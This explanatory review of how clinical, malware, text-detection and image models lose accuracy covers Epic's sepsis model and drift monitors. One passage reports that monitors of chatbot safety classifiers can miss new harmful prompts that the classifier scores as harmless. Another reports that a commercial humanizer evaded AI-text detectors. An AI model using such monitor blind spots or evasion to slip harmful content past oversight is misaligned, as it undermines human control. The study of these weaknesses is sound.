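However, an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about the patient. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Perhaps more than half of the fall in Epic's model therefore came from the harder task and the rest from losing the orders, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Epic's model did no better than the simple one when it had to predict without clues from doctors,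 which is what a hospital would have bought it to do.

False alarms were also worst there, with only 5% of the early alerts correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% would be a reasonable compromise with alert fatigue.

### Other hospitals and a newer model

Michigan could have been an unusually difficult place for the model, so results from other hospitals matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results for the first version, covering more than 900,000 stays. The average AUROC was 0.65, and individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel, Crusco and colleagues estimate that nearly all of this variation reflects real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. The evidence is also narrower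 than it appears. Two results come from the Michigan hospital in overlapping periods, so some patients count twice, and the other nine come from a single study.

That study compared nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a commercial sepsis model for children also fell short of its developer's figures in two emergency departments.

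In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned its first-generation models. It released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which combines many small decision trees. Epic trained this version using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, and more than 100 were still using the first.

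Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, in 227,091 visits to four health systems. The old model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the system, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model still had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. It seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions than the old one.

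Its miss rate is harder to judge because Wong and colleagues fixed it at 40%, by setting the threshold in each health system so that the model would catch 60% of cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss considerably more cases if it used Emory's. Between 13% and 26% of alerts were right.

The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of a visit before a blood count was available. The model could not have helped them, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

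Clinicians in this test could see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis, and so made the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores, and still found an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flags were correct. No more than half of the flags were correct at any threshold.

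A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and testers can evaluate the model per patient or per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version both ways at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each correct one. Checking throughout the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for each correct one.

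Grading by patient makes a model look better for two reasons. It ignores false alarms long before a patient develops sepsis, and most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm muted a later correct one. Epic's model did worse in this test than in the two larger ones, where the AUROC for individual scores was between 0.75 and 0.86 over similar periods. The hospitals in the larger tests had retrained the model on their own patients, unlike the hospitals in this one.

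Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system, seems to have transferred more easily to another health system. Duke's first account of its use, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, did not settle how well it would work elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine*).

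The gap between these figures and the 0.63 from Michigan may partly reflect the setting. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, whom a model can easily rank below someone with sepsis. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, Epic's newer model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Even Epic's old model reached 0.77 in one emergency department. The test at Summa Health is good evidence that Sepsis Watch can work at a second institution, but showing that it is better than Epic's model would require both systems to score the same patients. The test was also not fully independent, because some of the people who introduced Sepsis Watch at Duke took part in it.

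### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in its common form and 100 in a rare one. Model A catches 95% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones, for a total of 895. Model B catches 88% of both, for a total of 880. A hospital that picks the model with the higher overall detection rate gets model A and misses 60 of the 100 rare cases, when model B would have missed 12.

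Researchers at MIT found that this kind of reversal can happen when a model moves between hospitals. Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ranked them by accuracy there. They then ran the models on data from a second setting and searched for cases that the top-ranked models tended to get wrong. Depending on the dataset, the best model on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. In chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged heart, an enlarged central chest cavity, or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

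The team tried to exclude cases that were simply hard, and attributed the reversals to shortcuts, such as relying on a mark that only one hospital puts on its X-rays. Salaudeen's method searches for the groups on which good models do badly, so the 75% is not a typical failure rate. The figure also describes a model's rank, and the worst of several good models may still be acceptable. But the work undermines the common assumption that the best model at one hospital will also be the best for patients at another.

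In the Tufts data from Tuttle and colleagues, Epic's newer model caught 62% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 25. It caught 67% among patients over 69 but only 35% among the youngest adults, those under about 34, missing about 35 of their 54 cases. Yet its AUROC was higher for the youngest group (0.87) than for the oldest (0.75). The model ranked young patients well, but most of them scored low, so a threshold that suited the whole hospital was too high for them. A hospital that compared age groups by AUROC alone would conclude that the model worked best for its youngest patients.

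### Detectors of machine-written text

Tests of AI-text detectors give conflicting results, even though testers can know for certain which texts a chatbot wrote. They can take human text from before chatbots existed and have a chatbot write the rest.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four language models write counterparts of similar length and content, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages, and its AUROC was at least 0.998 for every kind of text. GPTZero's was sometimes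 as low as 0.96. The free detector often performed close to chance.

The two economists also proposed a way to choose a threshold. An institution decides what share of human-written texts it will tolerate having wrongly flagged, then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit. At a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught machine-written text reliably.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, judged Pangram and GPTZero much more harshly. They used 642 abstracts from scholarly articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each: a rewording based on the abstract alone, a rewording made with access to the whole article, and a new abstract written from the article. The researchers then ran all the texts through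 Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" program.

Their results agree with those from Chicago on two points. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from before chatbots, and Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch. GPTZero missed about 15% of those. Both detectors missed more of the reworded abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of them in the older group and 80% in the newer one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

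Whether those results are good depends on what the institution wants to detect. Pangram flagged 80% of the newer reworded abstracts, which is a 20% miss rate if the institution forbids any rewording by a chatbot, but an 80% false alarm rate if it allows authors to polish their own work with one. Karr and colleagues stress the second reading and conclude that using the detectors punishes honest editing. That is a fair warning to universities, but the researchers told Gemini to rewrite the abstract and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

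Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions on sale in June 2026 with a different complication. It had three leading language models write passages of about 500 words, some from a short prompt and some after reading five passages by a particular author and being told to imitate the style. Its results and those of Karr and colleagues for 2023 to 2025 show how far the miss rate of one product can move with the material:

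| Text | Tester | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% |
| Written in imitation of an author | Epoch AI | 10% | 11% |
| Scientific prose in imitation of an author | Epoch AI | 25% | 24% |
| New abstract written from an article | Karr and colleagues | 3% | 15% |
| Author's abstract, reworded | Karr and colleagues | 20% | 52% |
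| All Gemini versions after the humanizer | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 96% |

The result in the last row conflicts most directly with the Chicago study, because Jabarian and Imas also tried a humanizer, StealthGPT, and Pangram still caught nearly everything. The two tests used different humanizers on different kinds of text, almost a year apart, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, so a student who cares about the content might not be able to use such a program so freely. Still, near-total evasion by one commercial humanizer is enough to show that a low miss rate on unaltered text is weak evidence that a detector will catch people who try to avoid it.

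Human editing also changes the scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors scored the edited versions higher and others scored them lower, so two universities using different detectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same careful author.

A product's miss rate also depends on how testers classify its answers. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text as mixed, part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted this as a miss, since a machine had written the whole passage. Counting mixed labels as catches would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) was more lenient, counting a miss only when a commercial product labelled a machine-rewritten abstract as fully human. For detectors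 they trained themselves, the researchers set the threshold at the score that only 1% of a set of human abstracts reached, much as Jabarian and Imas recommend.

Karr and colleagues based their main results on a threshold of 0.5, which understated Pangram's ability to tell reworded abstracts from originals. On the older abstracts, its AUROC for this task was 0.98, yet at 0.5 it flagged only 64% of the reworded versions and none of the originals. Many of the other reworded versions evidently scored below 0.5 but above nearly all the originals, so a lower threshold could have caught more of them with few false alarms. A small reduction made little difference on the newer abstracts, where lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of reworded versions flagged from 80% to 85%.

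Nobody knows which of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 were written with a chatbot. Pangram flagged 15% of them overall, 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues suggest that style explains the difference, since theologians use more long and academic words. But the detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and theologians presumably wrote in much the same style then. Some of the recent authors probably used a chatbot, in which case the flags on their abstracts were correct.

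### Finding the cause

Epic's first model missed 1,709 cases in the Michigan test, but the counts alone are not enough to determine why. Billing codes in the training data, dependence on doctors' orders, sicker patients and a high threshold could each have contributed. The most direct way to separate these causes would be to retrain the model several times, for example once without antibiotic orders, and see which misses disappear. Epic owns the model, so Kamran and colleagues had to build a different one for comparison.

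The second version's better results do not settle the matter either, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the type of model at the same time, and also let hospitals retrain the model. Retraining may matter less than the other changes for ranking patients. The Tufts hospitals had not retrained the model, but their AUROC of 0.86 per patient is well within the range of the four health systems in the test by Wong and colleagues, all of which had. This is only weak evidence, because the hospitals differ in many other ways.

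Karr and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with text. Pangram and GPTZero gave higher scores to abstracts with more words of at least ten letters, and the humanizer's output contained fewer such words. Both findings are consistent with long words raising the score. But the researchers pooled the authors' abstracts with Gemini's versions, so Gemini may also use many long words while the detectors recognise its prose by some other feature.

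## Studies that follow a detector over time

To find out whether a detector performs worse over time, researchers train it only on cases from before a chosen date, leave it unchanged, and measure its sensitivity separately for each later month or year. Since the detector stays the same, a drop in sensitivity larger than chance would explain must come from a change in the cases or in how the testers label and score them.

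### Why the order of the data matters

Many developers instead pool the cases from all years and split them at random into a training set and a test set. This is reasonable if the target stays the same, but if it changes, the split lets the detector train on later cases than it would have in use. Malware, for instance, comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a new family appears in June 2016. A detector trained on programs from 2014 has had no examples like it. If developers pool the programs from 2014 to 2016 and split them at random, some members of the family almost certainly end up in the training set, and the detector then easily recognises those in the test set.

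Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They took two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, in line with estimates of the real share. They scored the detectors with F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

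F1 = (2 × true positives) / (2 × true positives + misses + false alarms)

The Android malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when researchers split the apps at random into training and test sets. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, their average scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

Testing in time order can still hide a detector's decline if the test contains too much malware. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with random mixing and 0.96 in time order. A program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a collection, so MaMaDroid's score had little room to fall. Developers can also get misleading results by taking their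 harmless apps from one period and their malware from another. A detector can then score well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for, a shortcut that is useless in practice.

### Twelve years of Android malware

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, applied the same kind of test to just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. Their detectors don't run an app. They examine its code and its manifest, a file that lists the permissions and components the app uses. The researchers trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, but kept back the last month of each year for the first test. These are the results for the one that did best in that test, which combines many small decision trees:

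| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The detector went from missing almost nothing to missing most malware, while its false alarms became rarer. Anyone judging it by complaints from the developers of harmless apps would have thought it was improving. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware, but the drop in AUROC means the detector had also become worse at telling malware from harmless apps.

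The decline was uneven. The miss rate for 2016–2017 has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so the detector probably missed about 20% of malware in one of those years and 80% in the other. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on apps from 2013, and some did better on apps from 2018–2025 than on apps from 2016–2017. An old detector can apparently recover a little when the malware in circulation happens to resemble the malware it was trained on.

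Part of the decline comes from malware authors adapting to detectors. Haque and colleagues describe malware authors who replace suspicious function calls or alter the manifest. The makers of SoumniBot, an Android trojan, garble its manifest to defeat analysis. *DRMD* (2025) adds that malware authors imitate harmless apps, which also change as developers add features. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call one another. Haque and colleagues consider the tactics of malware authors the most important cause of change, but the miss rates can't confirm this, because a malicious app from 2024 uses newer Android functions than one from 2013 even if its author made no attempt to evade detectors.

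These figures also depend on the collection of apps. Both teams took their apps from the same archive, AndroZoo, and counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs, which are probably the hardest to classify, so misses could be more common in practice. On an older collection, the same type of detector, trained on apps from 2012, missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and 45% from 2015 to 2018.

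Retraining helps, though it can also cause new misses. Kamol and colleagues tested a method in which people label 400 new apps each month and the detector is then retrained. Its F1 was 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025, compared with 0.36 in that last period for a detector that was never retrained. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier Android work, also found that detectors may not remain consistent even with retraining.

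The main limit on keeping a detector up to date is the supply of labels. More than 300,000 new malicious Android programs appear each month, according to *CITADEL* (2025), and antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a label for a new variant. *DRMD* cites an estimate that an average company can review 80 programs a day by hand, which is less than 1% of the total.

Some newer systems use AI agents that examine an app and reason about what it is for, instead of training on old malware. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one such system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from each year from 2017 to 2021, while that of an older detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92% to 62%. The new system's sensitivity still dropped to about 77% on apps from 2021, because it relies on running each app, and some malicious code becomes active only under certain conditions. A similar system in *MARD*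 (2026) kept its F1 above 0.84 over five years.

Both results are promising, but the tests may not have truly followed time order. If the language models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test. The comparison with older detectors is also uncertain, since *MARD* reports an accuracy of 71% for CL-Malware in 2021, almost ten points higher than *Moirae* does.

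### A student-risk model

Detectors can also get worse when nobody is trying to evade them. Siberian Federal University in Russia runs a service called Pythia, which predicts which students will fail at least one course in the current semester, so that staff can help them in time. *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success* (Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov, 2025) followed two of its models after release. One relies mainly on records that change slowly, such as past grades. Its initial performance was moderate, with an F1 of 0.74, but hardly declined. The other uses weekly data from the university's e-learning site, such as clicks, submitted assignments and scores so far. It was trained on data from 2022, and its performance declined considerably.

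The developers had tested the second model by cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and uses each in turn as the test set, and found a sensitivity above 0.99. Janosi, in *AI Models Lose Accuracy After Deployment as Data Changes*, reports that the sensitivity later fell to 0.58, which means the model missed more than four in ten of the students who failed. Kustitskaya and colleagues list new curricula, different students and changes to a university's software among the possible causes of such drift. For example, a lecturer who redesigns a course page may change how many clicks an assignment takes without changing how well students understand the subject. The most effective remedy was to leave out the data that had drifted most, but this did not improve the model much.

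Some of the apparent fall may be due to an inflated initial score. Each student has one record for every week of the semester, all with the same final result. If the developers split these records at random between training and test data, the model could have been tested on students it had been trained on, and 0.99 would overstate its performance on new students.

Help from staff also lowers measured sensitivity, because a flagged student who then passes no longer counts as a real case. But this can't explain much of the fall. If the model flagged 99 of every 100 students heading for failure, staff would have to help all but one or two of the 99 pass before its measured sensitivity fell to 0.58.

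### How scoring can exaggerate a fall

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, worked out how much of an apparent fall in performance came from scoring. Their system recognises places rather than raising alarms, but the same problems affect detectors. A smartphone carried through a mine records small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. A neural network uses these to identify which stretch of tunnel the person is in, to within about 25 metres, and usually also the direction they are walking. The researchers trained networks on recordings from an old silver mine in Germany to choose among 95 possible answers.

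Near-copies of test data in the training set can greatly inflate test results, as happened in the mine study. The networks read short windows of the recording, and neighbouring windows could share more than 99% of their measurements, so a random split put near-copies of most test windows into the training set. The networks' median precision was 0.99 with a random split, 0.80 when the test recordings came from a phone that was not used in training, and 0.53 when they also came from a new person.

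After 34 months, the team returned with a newer phone and tested the old networks again. The most successful type had scored 0.66 on a new person during the first visit and now scored 0.19, an apparent fall of 47 points. Platte and colleagues divided it into three parts:

- About 23.5 points came from places that were no longer accessible. Only 42 of the 95 answers could still occur, but the average counted the other 53 as zero.
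- About 21.4 points disappeared when an answer one stretch away from the right one counted as correct. Someone had removed the markers that divided the tunnel, and the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, which blurred the boundaries.
- About 2.1 points remained as a possible effect of real change.

Platte and colleagues warn that the last figure is too low, because accepting neighbouring stretches would have helped even random guesses about half as much. They are confident only that real change accounts for no more than 23.4 of the 47 points, and some of that may be due to the new phone.

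Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus programs' verdicts on whether an app is malicious take about a year to stabilize. When a malware detector is tested on recent apps, some of its apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

### A monitor for detectors in use

Researchers who look back over several years can wait for the true outcomes, but an operator needs to know now whether a detector still works. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and of a bad loan only months after granting it. At Pythia, nobody knows who has failed until after the exams.

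Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a monitor that needs only a few true answers at a time. Suppose a detector was wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases that people checked before its release, and the operator is willing to accept an increase of 5 percentage points. The monitor then works as follows:

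1. It calculates how high the error rate before release could really have been. The simplest formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate, where n is the number of checked cases and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher still. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.025, this adds 4.3 points and gives an upper limit of 9.3%.
2. Each week, people check a small random sample of new cases, and a second model labels a much larger number. Say the detector is wrong on 8% of the large set if the second model's labels are right. On the small sample, it is wrong on 9% by the second model's labels but on 12% by the true answers. The second model seems to understate the error rate by 3 points, so the estimate for the week is 11%.
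3. The monitor averages all the weekly estimates since release and subtracts a margin to get a lower limit. The margin is wide enough to cover every week at once, since an ordinary margin would eventually fail by chance if someone checked it week after week.
4. It raises an alarm if the lower limit is above 14.3%, which is the upper limit from before release plus the 5 points that the operator accepts.

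Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no greater than the sum of the risks accepted in steps 1 and 3, however poor the second model is. If each risk is 2.5%, that chance is at most 5%. The proof requires the checked cases to be a random sample of what the detector processes, so it doesn't apply when the checked cases are frauds that a bank discovered through complaints.

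The proof also does not show how quickly the monitor detects a real decline. If the detector works as before for 20 weeks and then starts to err on 25% of cases, its average error rate since release takes another 18 weeks to pass 14.3%, even without the margin in step 3.

Rare targets are a bigger problem for a monitor that tracks the overall error rate. If 1% of cases are real and the detector begins to miss all of them, the overall error rate rises by at most 1 point, and the monitor never raises an alarm. An operator worried about misses has to measure errors among real cases only, which requires finding enough of them independently of the detector.

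Some systems automatically receive the correct answers for part of their data. Mobile networks transmit known reference signals, which receivers use to estimate how the air and surrounding buildings distort a transmission. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, hide some of these signals from the model that makes the estimate and check how well it reconstructs them. Their monitor adds up any error above the normal level and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. In simulations, it met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases. Few detectors of rare events have a comparable supply of correct answers.

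### Alarms about changed inputs

When operators don't have the true answers, they usually watch the detector's inputs or scores for unusual changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on detectors that screen chatbot prompts for harmful requests. The monitor compares, for example, the latest 100 scores with 100 scores from normal operation. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of the normal scores but only 60% of the latest ones are below 0.2, the difference is at least 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a level rarely reached in ordinary traffic.

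Leong switched the traffic from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In 87% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a comparison stream that had no switch. With sets of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm. But when Leong gave one of the detectors a wider variety of harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, because the monitor was responding to a real but harmless change in the traffic.

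Monitoring a detector's scores is also a poor way to find misses. If a new kind of harmful prompt appears and the detector flags it, the scores jump and the monitor raises an alarm, although the detector is working. If the detector classifies the new prompts as harmless, their scores are low, like those of ordinary traffic, and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

Small changes are hard to detect too. In one of Leong's simulations, the monitor detected a change in at least 80% of runs only when 20% of the prompts had changed. A monitor that accumulates small deviations reached that detection rate when 4% had changed, but it needed about 930 prompts.

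Monitors of inputs have a similar weakness, because the same change in inputs can be harmless or harmful. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If the records show a drop in listening, customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database fault may have left some customers unmatched to their listening and recorded it as zero, although they are as loyal as before.

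Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and tried two established ways of estimating the model's performance without new answers. Reweighting gives more weight to those old cases that resemble the new data, which assumes that the customers have changed. Transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old answers, which assumes that only the records have changed. The table shows how far each estimate of F1 was from the true value:

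| What changed | Reweighting | Transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was correct. When both things changed at once, the operator would have done better to assume that performance had stayed the same. The size of a change in the data is also a poor guide to its effect on a model. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of data columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one column can do serious damage.

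Detecting a decline reliably therefore requires people to keep checking cases after release, and few makers of medical AI plan for this. One review found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals can test the tools themselves, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with Epic's sepsis model, but they have to repeat the test to see whether a tool is getting worse.

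## Experiments that change the input and watch the detector

When a detector gets worse over several years, it is hard to tell why, because many things have usually changed at once. In an experiment, researchers change only one thing about a case that the detector gets right, so if the detector then misses it, they know the cause. They can also vary the size of the change to find out how large it must be before the detector misses the case.

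### Blur, noise and bad weather

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked developers not to train on it, because it was meant to test how networks perform on damage absent from their training data.

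To score a network on one kind of damage, they add up its error rates at the five strengths and divide the total by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They then average over the 15 kinds and multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, which means that on average it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged photographs it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

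Image models have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C for the model of that name. This may be a plain error rate rather than a score relative to AlexNet. If so, the relative score would be at most about 45, still far better than ResNet-50's, because AlexNet was wrong on 43.5% of clean pictures and presumably on more of the damaged ones. One likely reason for the progress is that newer models were trained on pictures with such damage. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are fairly robust to many common kinds of damage, and attributes this to how often the same effects occur in their enormous training sets.

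This explanation implies that a model may still fail on damage that is rare in its training data, even if the damage looks slight. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models with public weights, using 133 versions of 49 kinds of change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points. A mild "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changes such as resampling a picture at a different resolution or stretching small regions of it. These changes disturb the fine arrangement of the pixels, whereas darkening leaves every edge where it was. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at handling this kind of disturbance.

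Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the mild changes lowered its score by no more than one point. A test that averages over all the changes would therefore make the models look safe, even though a single unsuitable resizing step in a company's software could apply a harmful change to every picture. The results also suggest a problem for systems that check their own image quality, like the one Tesla added to its cameras. If engineers design the check around what looks bad to a person, it may reject dark pictures that the detector can handle and accept slightly distorted ones that the detector can't.

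Counting right and wrong answers can hide some of the harm done by corrupted inputs. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and also recorded how each model divided its confidence among the possible answers. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because a few wrong answers happened to flip to right ones, even as the models' confidence became less reliable. Similarly, if blur lowers a detector's score for a real case from 0.9 to 0.55 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the detector still raises the alarm and the test records no harm, but a little more blur would cause a miss.

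### Unusual angles and settings

Photographs that people put online mostly show things in typical positions. A chair, for example, stands upright on a dining room floor, and the camera faces it. A network trained on such photographs can use the room and the angle as shortcuts. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, was designed to remove these cues. Paid participants photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and the camera position.

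Six well-known networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the kinds of object that occur in both. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst viewpoints. Most of the lost accuracy returned when the researchers counted only the more favourable conditions. This is good evidence that the networks had relied on typical settings and angles, and that the drop was not simply due to poorer photographs.

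Much of this gap has since closed. DINOv3 identifies 79.0% of the objects in ObjectNet correctly, against 88.4% on ImageNet's validation pictures. But working out how an object has been turned is harder than naming it, and current models often do it poorly. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models recognise a letter or other written character after rotation. Four models from the Qwen family recognised between 0% and 27% of the rotated characters, depending on the model and the script, and rejected at least 94% of the pairs that did not match. One of them scored 50% overall on handwritten English letters by rejecting every pair. Commercial models did better but still failed on some rotations.

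A change of viewpoint can be just as disruptive. *4MT-VLM* (2026) showed models a scene and then asked them to pick it out from four options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With more landmarks in the scene, its accuracy from a new viewpoint rose from 15% to 75%. Larger models were not reliably better. As the Qwen2.5-VL models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 30% to 75% from the original viewpoint but fell from 29% to 20% from a new one.

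A few badly oriented pictures can also worsen the results for the others. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) examined models that estimate where each camera stood from several photographs of a place. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered every model's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one model, accuracy also fell from 0.87 to 0.70 for pairs of photographs that were both upright. This kind of error can occur with ordinary scenes if a phone or program stores some pictures the wrong way round.

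An experiment that rotates images must ensure that the right answers stay the same. Saxena and colleagues found that flipping pictures upside down hurt performance on MMBench more than 39 of 42 other changes at full strength, but they kept the original questions and accepted answers. If a question asks which of two objects is higher, a model that correctly describes the flipped picture is marked wrong, so part of the loss may not be a failure of the models.

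### Taking the picture away

ObjectNet removes the misleading cue and leaves the object. Saxena and colleagues did the reverse, removing the object but leaving other cues, by asking the models the same questions without the pictures. A model that still answers correctly must be using something else, such as the wording of the question or general knowledge of which answer is likely.

On MMBench, the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.0% without them, so seeing the pictures added 48.2 points. The most harmful of the 133 changes lowered its score by 30.2 points, to 60%, which removed about 63% of that gain.

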